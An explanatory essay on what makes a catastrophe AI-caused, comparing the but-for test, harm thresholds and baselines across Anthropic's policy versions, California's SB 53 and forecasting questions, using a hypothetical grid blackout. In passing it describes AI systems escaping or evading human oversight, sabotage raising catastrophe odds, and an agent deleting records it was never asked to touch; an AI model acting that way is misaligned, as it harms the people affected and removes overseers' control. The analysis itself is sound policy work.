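# When a catastrophe counts as AI-caused: the requirement that the AI system be a necessary cause

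## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused a catastrophe?

An AI-caused catastrophe is a disaster that happened because of an AI system, not just while one was running. Companies, lawmakers and forecasters use the idea in safety policies, statutes and surveys, but they disagree about how strong the causal link must be. Some require the AI system to be what philosophers and lawyers call a necessary cause, meaning that the disaster would not have happened without it. A much looser condition would include any disaster in which an AI system was present or in use, whether or not it made a difference. Disasters in this wider group are AI-involved, but only some of them are AI-caused.

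The term "AI system" is broad too. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards, defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual surroundings. The definition covers systems that act with varying degrees of human direction, including a chatbot, a program that predicts tomorrow's electricity demand, and a controller that switches power lines without human involvement.

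### How large a harm

No agreed line separates a catastrophe from a bad accident. In the first version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law on developers of the largest AI models, sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The figure of 50 was a drafter's choice, since an earlier committee analysis from the California State Assembly gives 100.

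Forecasters also need thresholds so that they can tell afterwards who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveys AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) and the general public. It defines a "harm event" as one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a catastrophe as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on the betting site Manifold, sets the threshold at $1 billion and counts each death as $10 million.

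| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA's text of SB 53 | more than 50 (or serious injuries) | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| Manifold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | thousands | hundreds of billions | very roughly $100 million |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion | $100,000 |

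The last column is the dollar threshold divided by the death threshold, a rate that only the Manifold question gives explicitly. The other rates range from $100,000 to $2 billion a life, so their drafters probably did not derive either figure from the other. A two-day regional blackout that killed 60 people and cost $4 billion would meet the thresholds in the California law and the Manifold question, and its deaths alone would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a harm event. It would fall well short of Anthropic's 2023 threshold and the MIT one.

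### Necessary, sufficient and incidental

Whether an AI system caused a catastrophe is a separate question from how large the harm was. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the dominant test of causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law is the but-for test. Under this test, the defendant's action is a necessary cause if the victim would not have suffered the same harm without it.

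The AI system must have been necessary for the particular catastrophe, not for catastrophes of that kind. The earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that lawyers ask what was necessary for this person's death on this day, not what deaths require in general. Storms can black out whole regions without software playing any part, so AI is not necessary for blackouts, but it may have been necessary for a particular one.

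A sufficient cause is a factor, or a set of factors, that brings about the harm whatever else happens. A single factor is rarely sufficient. For example, opening the circuit breakers on a main power line causes a regional blackout only if the remaining lines cannot carry the load and nobody closes the breakers again in time. Together, these conditions are sufficient, and each may be necessary. Calling an AI system a necessary cause is therefore a fairly modest claim, since the catastrophe may have many other necessary causes, including human ones and ones that contributed more.

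Incidental background is whatever was present when the harm occurred but does not help to explain it. In an example from the earlier edition of the encyclopedia, a motorist called Smith hits someone while driving a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour through a built-up area. His speed may matter to the case and the make of his car may not, though both are true descriptions of what he did.

The but-for test rules out most background factors, but not all. Nobody would have lost power if engineers had never built the grid, yet we wouldn't call building the grid the cause of the blackout. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton, 1992) examines a proposal by the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré for dealing with such factors. They proposed that the law use the distinction people ordinarily make between real causes and "mere conditions" among the things necessary for a harm. Hart and Honoré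 thought this distinction was often a matter of fact and not of legal policy, which others dispute. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* notes that critics have found the necessity test too wide, too narrow, or both. The grid example shows how the test can be too wide. It is too narrow when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, because neither was necessary.

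### One blackout, told three ways

Keep the blackout's size fixed and change only the part that AI plays in it.

In version A, the grid company has given an AI dispatch system (software that decides which power stations run and which lines carry current) direct control of the breakers. On a hot evening, a broken sensor reports a false overload, and the system opens the breakers on two main lines. The other lines take up the load, overheat and trip one after another. The company's human dispatchers, who had a second set of readings, would have left the lines alone. The blackout would not have happened without the AI system, so version A passes the but-for test.

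That verdict depends on human dispatchers having been the company's alternative to the AI system. If the alternative had been an older automatic controller wired to the same sensor, the lights might have gone out anyway, in which case the AI system would not have been a necessary cause. The test always compares what happened with an imagined situation, called the baseline, and whoever applies the test has to specify what replaces the AI system in it.

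Version A is also consistent with AI having made the grid safer. Suppose that human dispatchers used to cause three such blackouts a decade and the AI system causes one, on an evening when humans would have avoided it. The AI system is a necessary cause of that blackout. Whether AI increases accidents overall is a separate question. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) observes that accidents happen without AI, so AI makes things worse only if it causes more accidental harm than the systems it replaces. He describes two ways this could happen. AI might be more error-prone than people but cheap enough that firms use it anyway, or it might fail less often but, because it underpins a tightly connected system, bring down the whole system when it does fail.

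In version B, a screen in the control room shows an AI load forecast, an estimate of how much electricity the region will use over the coming hours. The operators do not consult it and work from a schedule they drew up by hand the day before. In the early evening, demand exceeds supply and the lines trip. The blackout would have happened without the forecast, so version B fails the test. Like Smith's Mercedes, the forecast was not a necessary cause. If an operator had instead seen a forecast that was too low and taken a power station offline because of it, the forecast would have been part of the reason for the blackout.

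In version C, a saboteur breaks into the grid company's network and opens the breakers himself. He got in with a phishing email, a message that imitates a trusted sender to trick someone into giving up a password, and he had a chatbot polish its wording. Whether the chatbot was necessary for the blackout depends on what would have happened without it. If he would have written a clumsier email that fooled the same tired employee, the chatbot made no difference. If the employee would have noticed the mistakes and reported the message, and the saboteur would then have given up, the chatbot was necessary.

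Many cases fall between those two and are harder to classify. He might have sent the clumsy email to forty more employees until one answered, or paid a friend to correct it, and brought the grid down a week later. It is unclear whether that later blackout, with perhaps 40 deaths instead of 60, is the same harm or a different one, and the but-for test can't be applied until somebody decides. In practice, an investigator could offer at most a probability.

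### Presence, necessity and blame

Discussions of AI disasters often conflate whether an AI system was present, whether the harm would have happened without it, and who is to blame. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the sources of risk into malicious use, competitive races between developers or states, accidents in organisations, and AIs that escape human control. Version A is an accident and version C is malicious use. The category doesn't show whether the blackout would have happened without the AI system, and it gives only a first hint about who is to blame.

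The presence of an AI system is usually the easiest thing to establish, because software leaves logs and purchase records. AI was present in all three versions. The versions differ in whether it was necessary, which is a judgement about what would have happened without it.

Causing a harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, while a person who causes a loss through lawful conduct may owe nothing. In modern law, according to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be responsible. The dispatch system in version A therefore cannot be legally responsible for anything, even if it was a necessary cause. A court might instead consider whether responsibility lies with the grid company, which let software switch main lines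 without human approval, the firm that sold the software, or whoever left the sensor broken. If all of them took reasonable care, perhaps nobody is at fault.

Suppose that in version B the forecast on the screen correctly showed demand passing supply at six o'clock. The AI system is still not a cause of the blackout. The operators may well be to blame, partly because they ignored the forecast.

In version C the saboteur is guilty whether or not he needed the chatbot, but the liability of the chatbot's maker is a separate question. Courts usually assess causation in two steps. They apply the but-for test, then consider "proximate cause", a looser inquiry into whether the link is close enough to justify liability. At the second step, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when someone freely and deliberately does harm for his own reasons, courts commonly treat his act as breaking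 the causal chain from an earlier contributor, even if the harm would not have happened without that contributor. On this reasoning, a chatbot could be a necessary cause of the blackout and its maker could still escape liability.

### Where the label makes a difference

Some of the most widely quoted numbers about AI risk depend on what respondents count as caused by AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven harm event by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Respondents most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks (versions A and C). Two experts could agree on every fact about how dangerous AI is and still give different figures if one counts every attack in which the attacker used a chatbot and the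 other counts only attacks that couldn't have happened without one.

The disagreement became clear when the institute considered larger catastrophes, which kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some of the forecasters who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every path to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected this premise and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial on their own. If a catastrophe counts as AI-caused whenever AI is involved, the first group is right almost by definition, because AI's share must approach 100% as the technology spreads, even if it makes no disaster more likely. But if AI has to be a necessary cause, its involvement proves little until someone shows that it changed the outcome.

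It is harder to judge whether an AI system was a necessary cause when the harm is diffuse. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 272 experts, which *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes in more detail. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. They expected competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power and false information to be among the most damaging. It is much harder to imagine a world without AI-written falsehoods, and to say which elections would have gone differently, than to imagine a control room without a dispatch system.

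A company can use the definition to limit what it promises. In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind their abilities. It focused those commitments on catastrophes that would not have occurred without the model. A large enough event like version A would meet that definition, but one like version B would not. Version C would be open to dispute because the answer depends on what the saboteur might have done otherwise. Anthropic has since replaced that text, and version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in April 2026.

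In legislation, classifying an incident as AI-caused can trigger a reporting deadline. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That is little time to establish whether an AI system was a necessary cause, which could mean working out what a criminal would have done with a worse email. The law uses a looser phrase, "materially contribute", instead of requiring strict necessity.

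Incident counts have the opposite weakness, because they apply a loose standard of causation. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm from AI. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, classifies more than 200 of the database's cases and describes its contents as harms that AI systems have been "implicated in". That phrase covers cases where the AI system was merely present as well as cases where it was necessary. A rising total may mean that AI systems are doing more damage, or only that more of them are present when damage occurs. An editor could reasonably include all three versions of the blackout, and anyone who read the total as a count of AI-caused blackouts would overcount by one, and possibly two.

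## Which definitions require the AI system to be necessary, and in what words?

Few definitions of an AI-caused catastrophe explicitly require the AI system to be a necessary cause. One that does is in the first version of Anthropic's safety policy. Most of the others are in the rules of forecasting questions, because question writers have to decide in advance which events will count. The wording varies enough that the same blackout can count under one definition but not another.

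### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, covers devastation that is "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". The words "wouldn't have occurred without it" are the but-for test, and "directly caused" adds a separate requirement that the model's causal role be direct.

Anthropic explained in a footnote that "direct" excludes broader social processes where AI may play an indirect part. The definition can still cover harm that a person does with a model's help, because Anthropic listed misuse as one of its two sources of catastrophic risk, alongside AI systems that act against their designers' intentions. So it can cover an attack with a weapon that the attacker could not have built without a chatbot's help. It would not cover a slow collapse of public trust caused by AI-written falsehoods,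 even if trust would have survived without them.

Read literally, the necessity clause would not cover an attack if the attacker could have got the same help from a rival company's chatbot, because the attack would have happened without Anthropic's model. The rival could make the same argument about its own model. In another footnote, Anthropic avoided this problem by assessing each model's risk against a world without other companies' language models. It reasoned that a rival's dangerous model does not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable.

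The thresholds that triggered stronger safeguards were based on increased risk rather than the but-for test, because a company has to choose its safeguards before any disaster, when there is no event to apply the test to. Anthropic promised stricter measures for any model that would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with what people could do with search engines and textbooks. If a model raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the risk triples, but one in three of the successful attacks would have succeeded anyway, and those attacks fall outside the policy's own definition of a catastrophe.

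Version 2.0 dropped the clause in October 2024. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but it no longer defined the phrase, and catastrophe is not among the twelve terms in the glossary. The changelog lists eleven notable changes without mentioning the definition, and Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives only general reasons for the update, such as a more flexible approach to risk. One plausible explanation is that version 2.0 tied each safeguard to a particular capability, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to obtain chemical or biological weapons, which made a general definition of catastrophe less necessary.

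Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, again includes a definition. In a footnote, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the risk of the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic explains there that it did not want to adopt any one statute's definition and that it deals with laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. This explains why Anthropic did not copy a statute, but not why it had dropped the necessity clause sixteen months earlier.

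In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. None of these concerns causation. But the new policy rests on the argument that the overall risk depends on what several developers do, and the old clause fits poorly with that argument, though Anthropic does not connect the two. If several companies' models could each give an attacker what he needs, no single model is necessary, and a definition that considers one model at a time could miss the danger.

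Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from July 2026, keeps the plain-meaning footnote. The only causal wording is now the word "from" in "harms from advanced AI", and the footnote doesn't specify how strong the causal link must be. Two thresholds elsewhere in the policy are more specific. One concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", and a system could meet that condition even if no catastrophe followed. The other, for novel chemical and biological weapons, does keep a counterfactual, since it concerns work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist, with AI models as of 2023 as the point of comparison.

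### Forecasting questions that use the test

Forecasters need rules that someone else can apply years later. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI risk, about events that would change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

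One interviewee worried about companies that hand important decisions to AI, cause damage on the scale of a major oil spill and carry on regardless. The resulting question requires a company worth, or earning, at least $1 billion to cause at least $10 billion in damage or 1,000 deaths by 2045. A panel of experts must conclude that this would not have happened without the AI systems the company used, and a second event of the same general type must follow within five years.

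This is a strict necessity test. The company causes the damage and the AI system only has to be necessary for it, so it does not matter whether the AI was more to blame than the managers. The AI systems must also be the company's own. The rule gives the panel no guidance on the hardest point, which is what the company would have used instead of AI.

McCaslin and colleagues' definition of AI-caused extinction, taken from a 2022 forecasting tournament, counts a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 if the fall would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, "but for" the substantial involvement of AI within the previous year. The phrase "extremely unlikely" loosens the test, because judges need not be certain what would have happened without AI. But the definition excludes a war that had an even chance of breaking out anyway, even if an AI system started it. It also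 excludes a war that began because of an AI system's work on missile warnings two years earlier, if the system had played no part since.

On Metaculus, a site where volunteers post probabilities for future events, the user lbiii (2024) asked about the same outcome in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. The question is part of a series named after the conditional-trees study.

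The Manifold question on a $1 billion loss requires the AI to be both a necessary and a direct cause, much as Anthropic did in 2023. The incident must be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it "should not have happened if the AI wasn't involved". Examples include the crash of an aircraft that an AI was flying and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. An unintended strike by AI-led weapons also qualifies if it would not have happened under human direction. This condition specifies human direction as the alternative to the AI system, whereas most of the other rules don't specify an alternative. The question's definition of AI excludes traditional software bugs and simple models built for one narrow purpose, such as speech recognition.

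Another Manifold market is about which organisation would be responsible if AI wiped out humanity. It normally resolves to whoever built the "most causally responsible" system, but if several AI systems cause extinction jointly, it resolves to every organisation whose system was a necessary contributor. The two rules could give different answers, because a system can be necessary while contributing much less than another.

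### Fault, malfunction and main causes

Many forecasting questions about AI disasters do not use the but-for test, and some rely on fault instead. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, one of a set associated with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, concerns deaths or damage within three days. The AI system must be the primary cause, which the rules liken to being legally or morally at fault. A bridge collapse would count if an AI system designed the bridge and no human reviewed the design. The rules contrast this with a human engineer who uses an AI system known to make mistakes and reviews its work.

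Taken literally, "legally at fault" would exclude nearly every case, since courts hold people and companies responsible, not software. The bridge example makes it clearer that an AI system is meant to count as the primary cause when no person came between its decision and the harm.

A Manifold market on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths before 2036 similarly requires an investigation to attribute a countable number of deaths primarily to the AI system. This excludes vague claims that a recommendation algorithm worsened mental health. In December 2025 the market's creator added that deaths caused by a fleet of self-driving cars would count even if the cars were safer than human drivers.

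Other questions require a malfunction. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* sets the threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires the event to involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly. It excludes disasters that a human ordered the AI to cause and those caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

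Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* is stricter still. It counts only AI actions that the operators could not reasonably have predicted, and it excludes incidents where they knew of the risk and ignored it. Perversely, this means a disaster is left out of the total because its operator was reckless. The definition of loss of control in Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* has no such exclusion. It covers AI systems that act in ways their developers did not intend, evade human oversight or behave autonomously in harmful ways, and the question requires damage directly attributable to that behaviour.

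Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The rule requires the catastrophe to result principally from the deployment of AI. "Principally" involves ranking causes by importance, which the but-for test cannot do.

The loosest wording requires little more than that AI be involved. The Metaculus question *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that an attack use large language models "in some important way".

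The causal wording varies almost as much within the conditional-trees study alone. One question requires AI to be "the cause of death" of 10,000 people in a year. Another excludes incidents that later analyses attribute entirely to human error or malice, so a partly human cause is acceptable. A third, on biological warfare, requires that AI "played a major role" in developing the weapon. The wording may vary so much because McCaslin and colleagues assigned each interview prompt to one main question writer, who tried to preserve what the interviewee had meant.

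### The same blackout under eleven rules

Assume that the blackout from the previous section is large enough for every definition and meets their conditions on dates and company size. In version A, the AI dispatch system opens the breakers after a false sensor reading. In version B, the AI system produces a forecast that nobody consults. In version C, the saboteur uses a polished phishing email.

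| Definition | Causal requirement | A: dispatch system | B: unused forecast | C: polished email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Direct, and would not have occurred without the model | Yes | No | Only if he would have failed without the chatbot |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Harm "from advanced AI" | Probably | No | Unclear |
| McCaslin and colleagues, company damage | Would not have occurred without the company's AI | Yes, as one of the two events | No | No |
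| McCaslin and colleagues, extinction | Extremely unlikely but for substantial AI involvement | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Manifold, $1 billion | Direct, and should not have happened without the AI | Only if the system is advanced enough | No | Doubtful |
| Manifold, Carlini question | AI is the primary cause | Probably | No | No |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | Investigation ties the deaths primarily to the AI | Probably | No | No |
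| Metaculus, malfunction | Unexpected AI behaviour, without human orders or negligence | Unclear | No | No |
| Manifold, rogue AI | Operators could not reasonably have predicted it | Unclear | No | No |
| Manifold, loss of control | Directly attributable to uncontrolled behaviour | Probably | No | No |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök series | Principally due to an AI failure | Probably | No | No |

Every definition excludes version B, because an AI system that nobody used is not a cause. The definitions differ most on version C. Anthropic's 2023 wording leaves open whether it counts, but the rules about fault and malfunction exclude it because a human chose to cause the blackout and the chatbot did what he wanted. The company-damage question excludes it because the chatbot was part of the saboteur's operation, not the grid company's.

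The broken sensor makes it hard to say whether the AI system malfunctioned in Version A. The system may have responded to the false reading exactly as its designers intended, in which case it is debatable whether it behaved unexpectedly. If the company had known about the sensor for months and failed to repair it, the company's negligence could exclude the event altogether, even though the AI system would still have been a necessary cause.

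The but-for test is stricter than the Carlini question in some cases and looser in others. If an older automatic controller would have opened the same breakers in version A, the blackout does not meet the necessity definitions. It could still count under the Carlini question, because the AI system made the decision and no human reviewed it. In version C, a chatbot whose help was indispensable to the saboteur meets the necessity test but fails the Carlini question, because it is not at fault.

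### How much the wording moves a forecast

Causal wording can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects an average of 1.6 disasters before 2032 in which an AI malfunction plays some part and the damage is large enough to count. If the disasters occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1.6), or about 80%.

Suppose she thinks that half of those disasters would have happened without the AI system. She then expects 0.8 disasters that pass the but-for test, and the chance of at least one falls to 55%. If a human was mainly at fault in half of the remaining cases, the expected number falls to 0.4 and the chance to 33%. With these invented proportions, changing only the definition lowers the forecast by almost 50 percentage points.

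In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance of a malfunction that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. In a copy from December 2025, Manifold's Carlini question implied a 36% chance of more than 100 deaths or $100 million in damage by 2027. The gap does not isolate the effect of requiring AI to be the primary cause, because the Manifold question also has a much earlier deadline, a three-day limit and a lower financial threshold, and very little play money was at stake.

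More recent figures have the same problem. In May 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a loss-of-control incident with over $100 million in damage during 2026 at 25%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey that spring and summer, the median expert forecast for an AI-driven harm event by 2050 was 62%. The two forecasts cover periods of one year and about 25 years, and their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000.

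Readers also can't safely attribute the difference between an old forecast and a new one to wording, because forecasts change even when the wording stays the same. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of an AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. By October 2025, the forecast had risen to 40%. Only 36 people had contributed to the earlier figure and 41 to the later one, so a few new forecasters or changes of mind could account for much of the rise. The LessWrong post subtracted 25% from 80% to estimate a 55% chance of a disaster between the two thresholds. With the October 2025 figures, the same subtraction gives 40%.

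In *Ragnarök Question Series*, Tamay asked forecasters for the chance that AI would be responsible if a global catastrophe occurred. The forecast was 35% in October 2024. It fell to 30% the following March and 27% by October 2025, as the number of forecasters grew from 368 to 433. This is a conditional probability, so it can fall either because forecasters worry less about AI or because they worry more about pandemics or nuclear war.

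The overall chance of an AI catastrophe is the chance that a global catastrophe happens multiplied by the 27% chance that, if one happens, AI causes it. Tamay (2018) defined a global catastrophe as a fall of at least a tenth in the world's population within five years. In August 2025, forecasters gave a 35% chance of one by 2100, which makes the overall chance of an AI catastrophe roughly 9%. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 2% chance of a far more extreme outcome, AI reducing humanity to below 5,000 people.

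Removing the causal clause does not necessarily raise the forecast either. The title of *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) mentions no cause, only the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as people across most tasks). Its forecast in October 2025 was also 2%, but the two questions cover different periods, so the match may be a coincidence.

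For extinction, the choice of forecasters has visibly affected estimates more than the wording of the definition has. McCaslin and colleagues used the 2022 tournament's "but for" definition with a group of experts that leaned heavily towards people worried about AI, and their average forecast was 17%. The median expert forecast in the tournament was 3%.

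## Without the AI system, what would have been there instead?

The but-for test can't be applied until someone decides what would have been there instead of the AI system. The main candidates are nothing, a person or ordinary software doing the same job, another AI model on the market, and a world without recent AI.

### Choosing a replacement

Assuming that nothing would have replaced the AI system makes sense when nobody would otherwise have done its task. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions with tools, with limited human direction) deletes a company's records while tidying files that nobody had asked it to touch, the records would have remained without it. The assumption works badly for jobs that somebody has to do. A large grid with no dispatcher would probably fail before long, so if we remove the whole AI system, it could hardly ever be a necessary cause of a blackout. If we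 remove only the bad command, almost every bad command is a necessary cause, including those that any competent dispatcher would also have given.

For such jobs, the natural comparison is with the person or software that the AI replaced. *MARIA* (2025), a framework for companies considering handing an existing process to AI, recommends estimating only the difference in risk between the old process and the new one, because the absolute risk of either is often too hard to estimate. Outcomes may take years to appear, checking them is expensive, and people often consider an old process safe merely by convention. After a disaster, investigators may likewise have a complete log of what the AI system did but only a vague idea of how often the old process failed. The old process can also stop being a realistic alternative. For example, five years after a grid company retires its dispatchers, it may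 employ nobody who could run the lines by hand.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. Meta's framework at that time came close to a but-for test, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if the threatened scenario would not occur without "this particular model". OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones, as long as the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise.

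Williams and colleagues think such comparisons can make the world less safe. Companies struggle to measure the abilities of their own models, let alone a rival's, and some harms grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model can add victims even if it adds no new ability. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but their GAMAB principle (French initials for "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards to match a careless rival is instead comparing itself with one of the worst products available.

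A rival's model is also the wrong baseline for deciding whether AI caused a catastrophe, because the comparison shows only whether one company's product was necessary.

### A world without recent AI

The remaining option is to imagine the world as it was before the current generation of models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a "pre-AI" baseline, as opposed to a "post-AI" one, which includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. For novel chemical and biological weapons, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy uses a pre-AI baseline, for example a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

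A fixed baseline date keeps the standard from shifting with every release, as it would if each new model were compared with the last one. But a 2023 baseline already includes AI. Companies were using AI to predict electricity demand by then, and a controller that learned its rules from data in 2021 could meet the OECD's definition of an AI system. That controller is part of the baseline, so a blackout it caused in 2026 would not count as AI-caused. The comparison also gets harder every year, because staff, training and other software change too. By 2040 it will be difficult to say how a laboratory or a grid company would have managed with the tools of 2023.

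Anthropic uses other baselines elsewhere in the document. If it concludes that the AI industry is creating a high level of risk and wants to go ahead anyway, it may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' systems unavoidably create. It promises to admit when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little. Its board and a separate oversight body must approve any risk report in which this argument plays a major role.

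For AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic compares the pace of progress with the pace it has observed or would expect without a significant contribution from AI. In July 2026 it clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. AI could therefore be a necessary cause of most of the progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold this way to detect acceleration, but this means a company can reject the but-for comparison for one danger and rely on it for another.

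*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that nobody had settled whether the baseline for comparison should include current AI systems and, if so, whether it should include the company's own or only its competitors'. It also warned against counting models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then justify recklessness by predicting that the others would be reckless. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still found no shared baseline. Some developers compare their models with human performance, for example, while others compare them with rival models.

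### One blackout, five answers

In version A of the blackout, the AI dispatch system acts on a false sensor reading. Whether the system was a necessary cause depends heavily on what we assume would have been there instead. Only that assumption changes in the table.

| In place of the AI dispatch system | What happens that evening | Was the AI system necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so nobody sends the command | The breakers stay closed | Yes |
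| Human dispatchers with a second set of readings | They leave the lines alone | Yes |
| An older automatic controller on the same sensor | It opens the same breakers | No |
| A rival firm's AI system on the same sensor | It opens the same breakers | No |
| Whatever the company could have bought in 2023 | It depends on what the company would have chosen | Yes, if it would have kept its dispatchers |

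The phrase "a human or ordinary software" is too vague to serve as a baseline, because comparing AI with it gives both answers. The 2023 row has a similar problem, since a date fixes which tools were available but not which one the company would have picked.

The best baseline for deciding whether AI caused the blackout is probably what the company would have used if no AI system had been available for the job. In version A that was human dispatchers, so the AI system was a necessary cause. The rival firm's system doesn't change this, because it is also AI. The drawback of this baseline is that the verdict depends on facts about the company, so the same software could make the same mistake at two grid companies and be a necessary cause of only one of the blackouts.

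### An outage that becomes a catastrophe

Even with the baseline settled, whether the AI system was a necessary cause can depend on how the event is described. Imagine that a storm knocks out a payment network, and an AI system in charge of the recovery restarts the servers in the wrong order. The outage costs $1.2 billion, but it would have cost $0.7 billion with the company's engineers in charge. The AI system was not necessary for the outage, which the storm caused, but it was necessary for the catastrophe if a catastrophe means at least $1 billion in damage.

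The general rule is that the AI system is necessary for a catastrophe when the harm would have been below the threshold without it and is at or above the threshold with it. The rule does not depend on how much harm the AI system added.

| Cost without the AI | Cost with the AI | Added by the AI | Necessary for a $1 billion catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
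| $0.99 billion | $1.01 billion | $0.02 billion | Yes |
| $5 billion | $9 billion | $4 billion | No |
| $0 | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | No, because there was no catastrophe |

An AI system that adds $20 million to losses just under the threshold can turn the event into an AI-caused catastrophe, while one that adds $4 billion to losses already over the threshold cannot. A drafter could avoid this by requiring the added harm itself to reach the threshold. Then only the $9 billion outage would count, and the payment network's would not. This rule better measures how much damage AI does, but it no longer tests whether the catastrophe would have happened without AI.

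With a threshold, investigators in version C need not decide whether a later blackout with 40 deaths instead of 60 would have been the same harm. If a catastrophe means at least 50 deaths, the later blackout would not have been one. But whether the AI system was necessary then depends on how many people would have died in a blackout that did not happen, which nobody can observe. If investigators thought the payment outage without AI could have cost anything from $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion, with every figure equally likely, there would be an 80% chance that it would have cost less than $1 billion, and they could say only that the AI system was probably necessary.

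### The probability of necessity

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013), written around 2000, gives a standard definition of such a probability. The probability of necessity is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that both in fact occurred. Because it applies to a disaster that has already happened with the AI system in place, this probability can be high even if such disasters are very rare.

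In the simplest case it follows from two risks. Write p1 for the risk of the harm with the AI system and p0 for the risk without it. Then:

probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1

If a region has a 0.3% chance of a major blackout each year with AI dispatch and a 0.1% chance without it, the formula gives 1 − 0.1/0.3, or two thirds. Among a thousand such regions with AI dispatch, about three will have a blackout in a given year. About one of the three would have had a blackout anyway, so the AI system was necessary for about two of the blackouts.

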